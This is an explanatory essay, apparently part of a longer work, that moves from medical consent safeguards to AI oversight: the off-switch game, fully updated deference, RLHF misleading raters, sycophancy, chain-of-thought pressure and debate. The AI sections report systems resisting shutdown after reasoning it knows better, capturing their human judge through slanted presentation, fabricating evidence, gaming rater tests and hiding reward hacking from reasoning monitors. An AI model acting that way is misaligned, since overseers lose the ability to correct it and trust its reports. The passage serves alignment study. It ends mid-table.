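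A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options, gives the chance of each outcome and asks patients what matters to them. It gives patients a source of evidence besides the doctor. In the 2024 edition of their review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials with about 108,000 people. They found that decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. People who used the aids were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Using an aid during a consultation made the consultation about a minute and a half longer.

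The 2017 edition reported that people who used decision aids were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, though the range of plausible results just included no effect. We would expect such a fall if doctors had been recommending operations that informed patients do not want, but the aids could also have been slanted against surgery. Whoever writes a decision aid chooses the options, figures and wording, so a device maker could use one to influence thousands of patients. Researchers could check for such slant by randomly assigning patients to aids on the same decision from sponsors with opposing interests.

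A second opinion gives the patient a judge who knows as much as the first doctor. In a 1974 study of second-opinion programmes in New York, Eugene McCarthy and Geraldine Widmer reported that consultants failed to confirm the need for surgery in about 18% of compulsory consultations and about 30% of those that patients had requested. The difference suggests that patients can sometimes sense a doubtful recommendation. But when two doctors disagree, the patient has to choose between experts without being one, and two surgeons may agree only because they share their profession's preference for surgery. In experiments published in 2015, Sah and Loewenstein also found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available, so the second doctor protects only patients who consult one.

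As a further safeguard in medical research, an ethics board in the United States must approve most studies on people before anyone enrols. The board must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and members with a conflict of interest must step aside. It can stop a dangerous study even if every patient would have consented. But it relies on the researchers' own documents and often does little to improve the consent form. Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2003) found that only 8% of the US medical schools they examined provided model consent language that met the school's own readability standard.

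Some boards are businesses that the organisation running a study can choose and pay. In a test reported in 2009, the US Government Accountability Office sent three such boards a proposal to study an invented surgical gel. Two rejected the study as too risky, and the third approved it unanimously. This suggests that a sponsor could find a lenient board by asking around, as plants in Gujarat could with auditors, though one approval is not enough to estimate how often boards fail. Regular tests with fake proposals, like back-checks, would measure each board's error rate.

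### The case for trusting a loyal doctor

Many patients do not want to judge the evidence themselves. In a US survey reported by Wendy Levinson and colleagues in 2005, 96% of respondents wanted their doctor to offer choices and ask for their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Under *Montgomery*, doctors need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that they would rather not hear them.

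The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the purpose of consent is to protect patients from deception and coercion, and that demands for ever more explicit consent misunderstand this purpose. In her view, patients do not need to understand every detail for consent to protect them, and they can reasonably rely on someone they have good grounds to trust.

A *duty of loyalty* requires the doctor to put the patient's interests first. In *Canterbury*, the court said the patient's reliance on the doctor is a kind of trust that creates stronger obligations than an ordinary business deal. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect medical judgment. John Moore's doctor had removed his spleen to treat leukaemia and developed a valuable cell line from his tissue without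 telling him.

A surgeon's loyalty can make consent better evidence that an operation is suitable, even if patients understand no more than before. In the earlier example, patients raised the likelihood ratio of consent from 3 to 6 by refusing half of the unsuitable operations. A more loyal surgeon who recommended only half as many of those operations would have the same effect, even if the patients understood nothing and agreed to everything. Loyalty matters most when a decision is too complicated for any leaflet to make simple, or when patients are too ill or frightened to study one.

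Patients cannot see loyalty, though, and may mistake a pleasant manner for it. In the study of chemotherapy patients, those who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to believe wrongly that the treatment might cure them. A doctor can also feel loyal and still give slanted advice. The duty needs support from rules about money, such as the US law that generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services to businesses they have a financial stake in. Paying doctors a salary removes the reward for each extra procedure, but Johnson and Rehavi's results suggest that a hospital with its own budget to protect can tilt treatment toward fewer procedures. Health systems could look for such a tilt by regularly comparing how their doctors treat colleagues with how they treat similar patients who know less about medicine.

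## When an AI has reason to defer to a human verdict

A surgeon who is unsure whether a patient would want an operation has a good reason to ask. The surgeon wants the patient to do well, and the patient may know something the surgeon does not. Some researchers hope to give AI systems the same reason for *deference*, which here means letting a human verdict decide whether the system acts.

### The off-switch game

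Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot whose only goal is to benefit a particular person, but which is unsure what would benefit her. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be positive or negative. She knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
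- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in this game has a reason to keep the switch. A rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting yields *U* in those cases and 0 in the rest, or max(*U*, 0). Without asking, the robot can only choose whichever of acting and switching off looks better on average. Waiting is never worse, because

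E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. In every case max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average must be at least as large as the average of *U* and at least as large as 0. If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Even a confident AI can have reason to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an AI assistant that could book a hotel for its user and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks, she refuses one time in ten, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

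### Free evidence and binding verdicts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of a decision for someone who can ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof. A person who sees the evidence before deciding can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. They could still choose the act they would have chosen without the evidence, so they cannot expect to do worse, and they expect to do better unless the same act is best whatever the result. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had reached similar conclusions before Good.

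Neth distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from her. A system that defers must do what the person decides, so it cannot act after she refuses. The difference matters only if she sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the judge to make mistakes at different rates on good and bad actions. If the judge approves a share *g* of good actions and a share *b* of bad ones, deferring is worth

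0.6 × *g* × 10 − 0.4 × *b* × 10 = 6*g* − 4*b*.

| Judge | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Value of deferring | Value of hearing the verdict, then choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sound | 90% | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Captured | 90% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Uninformative | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Deferring to the captured judge is worse than acting alone, which is worth 2. The judge approves 90% of actions whatever their quality, so a system that has to obey is in effect acting alone with a one-in-ten chance of a random veto, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A system that could ignore the judge would do so and get 2, as Good's theorem implies.

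Deferring is better than acting alone as long as the judge's vetoes prevent more harm than they block benefit. In this example, a judge who vetoes 10% of good actions blocks benefits worth 0.6. Vetoing bad actions makes up for this loss only if the judge approves fewer than 85% of the bad actions.

The more confident a system is, the lower the rate of human error at which it stops deferring. The hotel assistant would stop asking if it estimated that the user's answer had more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. In the example with stakes of 10 either way, a system would act alone rather than defer to the sound judge once it was more than 90% sure that the action was good.

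Sometimes an AI should act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning is dangerous in an overconfident system. If the system is 95% sure its action is right, it values acting alone at 9 and deferring to the sound judge at 8.5, so it acts alone. If the true chance that it is right is 60%, acting alone is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.

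Neth considers this a serious problem for the whole approach. Uncertainty was supposed to keep a system under control even if its designers could not specify human preferences correctly. If people make mistakes, the designers must instead give the system the right starting beliefs, which may be just as hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an underconfident system is ineffective, so the designers cannot solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible.

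The result also depends on the assumption that asking doesn't reduce the system's payoff. Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that small changes to this assumption, or to the assumptions that the game happens only once and that the human is rational, can produce systems that resist correction. In the example, deferring to the sound judge yields 3 more than acting alone, so a system would stop asking if each request reduced its payoff by more than 3.

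### When the system shapes the verdict

So far the judge's error rates have been fixed, but a capable system could change them. It may decide what the judge reads, which alternatives to mention and how to describe the risks. Suppose it finds a way of presenting its proposals that turns a share *m* of the sound judge's refusals into approvals, whether the action is good or bad. When the presentation works, the result is the same as if the system had acted alone, which is worth 2. Otherwise the judge's own verdict stands, which is worth 5. Deferring is therefore worth

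5(1 − *m*) + 2*m* = 5 − 3*m*.

If the system's presentation always persuades the judge to endorse what the system would have done anyway, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting alone. The verdict gives the system no new information, because all the judge's evidence comes from the system, so the verdict can depend on the facts only through what the system already believed.

A formula from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues makes the same point. If the system's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

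*σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*.

Here *s* is the average rate at which the judge's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the judge overrules the system's best guess. If the judge is no more likely to approve better actions than worse ones, *s* is zero and deferring has no advantage, however uncertain the system is.

A system that has captured its judge can correctly conclude that it has no reason to defer. It may still ask for permission, since a judge who always approves doesn't constrain it. Frequent requests for permission are therefore weak evidence that anyone controls the system.

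In this example, a system that wants the person to do well has a reason not to persuade her, because persuasion lowers the expected result from 5 to 2. But if it is wrongly sure that its proposal is good, it will expect persuasion to help her. The obstetrician in the *Montgomery* case made a similar judgement when she did not tell her patient about a risk.

### Fully updated deference

An AI system that can learn from sources other than a person's verdicts may stop deferring to that person, even if nobody has influenced them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out in detail.

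Suppose a system thinks that one of three goals is right and that its programmers know which. It begins to pursue the first goal, sees the programmers heading for the off switch, and infers that the first goal is wrong, leaving the other two equally likely. A compromise between them would score 40 on whichever is right, while the programmers would score 60 if left to themselves. Of these two options, the system should choose to let them switch it off. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal more skilfully than they could. If this would score 90, the system should resist shutdown.

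In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from the off switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. According to Arbital, a system that has learned all it can will behave as if it had a fixed goal, because it averages over its remaining doubts. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

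If designers make a system believe that it cannot learn the right goal by watching people, they also remove its reason to defer when people decide to switch it off. That decision is human behaviour too, so the system would expect to learn nothing about the right goal from it.

Defenders of the approach reply that a system with sound starting beliefs would stop deferring only once it knew what people wanted, and that switching it off would then be a mistake by those people's own standards. On this view, the danger comes from bad starting beliefs and not from learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It might ask people about the colour, but if its starting beliefs ruled out every goal without paperclips, no answer would make it drop the plan.

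This reply is correct, but it gives up much of what an off switch is for. Designers want the switch in case they have made a mistake, which could include a mistake in the starting beliefs. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from the need for a system to accept redirection even if its code contains errors. In MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper*, Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

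Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and researchers could keep improving systems' models of human preferences in the meantime. Uncertainty could then be useful for a while, but it would not be a guarantee.

Designers could also make deference a goal in its own right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proposal by Nayebi that ranks a system's goals in strict order and does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. If deference ranks above the task, no gain on the task can justify disobedience. An obedient system could still mislead the person it obeys, so Nayebi also ranks truthfulness above the task.

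### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant, which is unrealistic when the system is more capable than its overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the system each see only part of the situation. It proves that the system can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the system knows, and that the system never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The second case includes a fully updated system and one whose overseer relies entirely on its reports.

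Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the system defer less. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant can see the type of code but not the version of the user's operating system, while she knows the version but not the type. The table gives the value of running the code in six equally likely cases.

| User's version | Type A code | Type B code |
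|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version, the assistant should always ask. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She then knows that any request concerns type B code, so she refuses only on version 1.0, for an average of 1.33. If the assistant always asked, she could not tell which type she was approving, and the average would be 1.17.

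The assistant defers less here because a request now carries a useful warning, and the user is better off. The share of decisions a system refers to people is therefore a poor measure of how well they oversee it. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, so less deference can still do harm.

They also study a person who does not treat the system's request as evidence. Giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so even a system whose goal is to benefit her may do better by keeping her less informed.

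Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a system and its overseer can fail together even though they want the same outcome. A warehouse robot is about to lift an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket will give way. The human operator cannot see this. For her, a safe retrieval is worth 430 and a dangerous one costs 840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so she expects the retrieval to be worth

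0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

If the robot asks and she does not take the question as a warning, she will approve. Asking costs 100, so the robot does not ask, and the load probably falls.

The operator would refuse if she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a danger. The robot is unsure of her priorities and assigns a 50% probability to her wanting to stop a dangerous retrieval. Asking would then lose 100 but prevent an average loss of 420. Tong suggests making requests rare enough to be informative. A robot that asked before every retrieval would give the operator no warning.

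### Wanting an honest verdict and wanting approval

All these models assume that the system gains when the person does. A system that gains from approval itself instead benefits when the judge is worse at telling good actions from bad.

In the example with stakes of 10, the sound judge approves 58% of proposals, and deferring to that judge is worth 5. A system that could persuade the judge every time would raise approval to 100% but lower the value of deferring to 2, so only a system that wants approval would gain from doing this. Now suppose the judge is already captured and approves 80% of bad actions, and the system could supply evidence that would make the judge sound again. Supplying it would raise the value of deferring from 2.2 to 5 but lower the approval rate from 86% to 58%, so only a system that wants good outcomes has a reason to do so.

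A system that wants approval and one that wants an honest verdict may both ask permission and stop when told to, so obedience does not distinguish them. Their interests diverge when they know something that would make the judge refuse. Researchers could test for this by giving a system, but not the judge, evidence against the system's own proposal and checking whether the system passes it on. Neither result would prove what the system wanted, because a system that stayed silent might have overlooked the evidence or been too sure of its proposal, and one that disclosed it might have known it was being tested.

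## Human raters and AI models trained on their approval

A model can acquire the habits of a system that wants approval even if its developers never intended it. Developers of chatbots commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly. By that stage the model has already learned to predict text from a huge body of writing and to imitate examples of good answers. RLHF then adds three steps:

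1. Human raters judge the model's answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' judgments and give each answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that it produces higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The raters act as the judge, and the model supplies both the answer and the argument for it. If raters cannot tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer, the reward model learns to score them alike, and the third step, which trains the model to earn high scores, makes both more common. Moral seduction changes the judge's standards, but RLHF can leave the raters' standards unchanged and still change the answers they see, without anyone intending to deceive.

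A small calculation shows the effect. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, treat the third step as a reweighting of the model's possible answers:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score),

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and every convincing mistake, and reject every obvious mistake. Suppose also that training multiplies the odds of an approved answer over a rejected one by 20.

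| For 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 81 |
| Wrong but convincing | 10 | 16 |
| Obviously wrong | 40 | 3 |
| Approved | 60 | 97 |
| False approval rate | 20% | 83% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 5 | 1.2 |

Training increased the share of correct answers, but it removed only mistakes that raters could see, so they now approve most of the mistakes that remain. Training on approval cannot distinguish correct answers from mistakes that convince the raters, so correct answers outnumber convincing mistakes by five to one both before and after. Although approval has risen from 60% to 97%, an approved answer is therefore no more likely to be correct than before.

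### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In their reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words, so few of the readers could have read one in full.

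The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments in this task. The other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. In a pilot, such raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and measured true correctness with the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

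| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of approval | 2.4 to 1.5 | 2.1 to 1.4 | 3.4 to 2.1 |

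Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. The likelihood ratios in the last row assume that raters approved every correct answer, so the true ratios must have been lower. After the task-specific training, raters in the reading task did worse than a coin toss.

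The raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so they were not careless. In every case the error rate rose for at least 71% of raters, too many for the result to come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. These models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when their answers were wrong. Because the researchers changed the reward but kept the training method, this comparison is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the harm.

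### What the models learned

Before RLHF, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more persuasive. In one answer about academic journals, the model supported the wrong choice with fabricated statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked them. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's reasoning errors were also harder to spot.

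The programming model learned to produce wrong programs that passed every test a rater wrote, without ever seeing those tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests while the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so raters could not follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

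*Probing*, a method for detecting deliberate deception from signs in a model's internal activity, did not help. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programming model. The evidence is limited to one probe on one small model, but it suggests that a detector built to catch planted deception can miss habits that a model picks up from ordinary training.

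The experiment has other limits. The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the raters had little time and could only mark answers right or wrong. The programming reward was also unusually crude. It was a fair stand-in for the raters, since it matched their verdicts nearly as well as they matched one another's, but a developer who had the full set of tests would use that set instead. Stronger models make fewer mistakes but may also defend them better, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Repeating the experiment with a current model and giving raters an hour per question would help to measure it.

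*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to create a false impression (*paltering*).

### Sycophancy

Raters may also approve an answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and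 users in a trial seemed to like it. User approval was part of both the training and the testing, so the testing was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on training from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, agreed with a user's opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

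Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. Models trained only to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers were about as sycophantic as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

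Human approval may still be part of the cause. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the example answers were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training, which could have made those answers sycophantic. Their result is compatible with the GPT-4o episode. A reward for approval can make a model more sycophantic, but a developer who removed that reward would still have to deal with the sycophancy in the example answers.

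### How firmly raters hold their views

RLHF also assumes that raters have stable preferences to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

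Real rating systems do not swap people's choices, so the experiment does not show that the data from those systems are wrong. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of them. Participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences.

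Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but errors from a blind spot that raters share do not. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, whoever controls how the options are presented has many opportunities to influence them.

Wu also found that a common quality check can miss bad labels. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences by just 0.9 points, though it noticeably weakened the scores. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

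### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this reasoning for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. It is useful evidence as long as training does not reward the model for making the reasoning look good.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

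If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on its written reasoning would have seen slightly less cheating, although the total had increased.

Clean reasoning also became much weaker evidence of honest work. If honest solutions never mention a shortcut, the likelihood ratio of clean reasoning fell from 8.9 (1 / 0.112) to 2.7 (1 / 0.364). The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

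OpenAI had earlier tested such pressure by giving models a lower reward when a monitor found "bad thoughts" in their reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, reports that models under enough pressure learned to hide their intent. Similarly, a company that punished employees for every worrying email would probably soon have fewer such emails, and its auditors would learn less from reading employees' email.

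Developers can avoid this by keeping some evidence out of training. The researchers in Gujarat did something similar when they took pollution readings that affected nobody's pay. But developers can easily break this separation by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such accident.

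### Which remedies help raters

More time should help raters catch mistakes, and Wen and colleagues relied on people without time limits to establish the correct answers. But more time may not be enough, because their task-specific reward model also learned from evaluators with no time limit, and the model trained on it still became better at misleading people. The reward model may have copied those evaluators imperfectly, or the evaluators may have had blind spots that extra time did not remove.

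Expert raters are expensive, so developers often have an AI judge do most of the rating and correct it with a few expert labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that it matters a lot which outputs the experts label. A judge can agree with experts on nearly everything a model normally writes and still overrate a few rare mistakes, which training then makes common. They therefore work out what the model would write if it were trained on the flawed judge, and have experts label a sample of that, with extra weight on rarer outputs.

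They tested the method on notes of medical appointments. The AI judge rewarded complete notes, so a model could score well by inventing vital signs such as a pulse rate. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the eight came from the model's ordinary output, but fell to 1.0% when the method picked them.

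In a second test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and the AI judge favoured agreement. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and training on the uncorrected judge would have raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate would still have been above 33%, but with the same number on targeted outputs it would have been 2.1%. The researchers calculated these effects from the formula instead of training the model, and in the medical test another AI model stood in for physicians. The results are therefore better evidence about where to use experts than about how reliable they are. If the experts share the judge's blind spot, their labels will not correct it.

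Replacing human raters with AI judges brings other weaknesses. Wu told fifteen AI models that they had chosen an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always noticed, much more often than the human participants did. But when Wu put social pressure on the models to change a choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

AI critics, which point out possible mistakes and leave the verdict to a person, look more promising. In a 2024 study at OpenAI, Nat McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers preferred a trained critic's comments on faulty code to human comments in 63% of cases. The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the critic alone. Wen and colleagues caution that few studies have tested such help on mistakes that are actually misleading. A critic trained on raters' approval could also learn to make persuasive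 but false objections. Debate between two AI systems is a more elaborate form of this help.

Developers can also collect ratings after people have seen the consequences. A shopper may like a confident recommendation until the product turns out to lack the promised feature. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues showed simulated outcomes to raters before asking for feedback, and the resulting models helped people achieve their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. The method depends on the simulation's accuracy, and waiting for real outcomes would be slow. Later ratings also cannot help with harm that the user never discovers, such as an unnecessary operation that goes well.

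Mechanical checks have the clearest support where they are possible, because Wen and colleagues' models improved and misled people less when they were rewarded for true correctness. But the check has to be thorough, since a model rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to pass simple tests. The benefit may also be limited to tasks a machine can check. In Yang and colleagues' study, one model's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points during a final stage of training on such tasks.

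## Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

A lone AI critic can mislead a rater as well as help, because nobody answers its objections. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge, much as opposed advocates do in court. Economists defend advocates partly because they gather evidence. Researchers hope that AI debate will also let people judge answers they could not work out themselves.

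*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a model by having copies of it play this game against each other, with one side winning whatever the other loses.

The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to sustain than to refute. If so, a system trained to win should learn to be honest, because its opponent would expose its lies.

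In principle, a short debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose an AI system says there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. The system must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opposing system points to that half. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

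Irving and colleagues prove a general version. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that need little memory but may take an enormous amount of time. A judge who checks answers without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real systems will not play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms.

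### Early experiments with a hidden text

To test debate, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created this gap in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by letting the debaters read a science fiction story while the judge saw only short quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of training on human approval. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

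| Judge's accuracy with a hidden text | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| AI experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| AI experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI experts, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI experts in the second row may have done well as consultants because they were bad at deceiving the judge. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that making the models more persuasive made AI judges more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy.

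Hiding a text from the judge creates an artificial kind of ignorance, because one good quotation can supply the missing facts. A person overseeing a more capable system might have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added questions in mathematics, coding and logic that the AI judge could read in full. Debate still beat consultancy on every task. But when nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues add that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time.

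### A critic with nothing hidden from the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both artificial features. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model also acts as the critic, stating whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an assigned answer.

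The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

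| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
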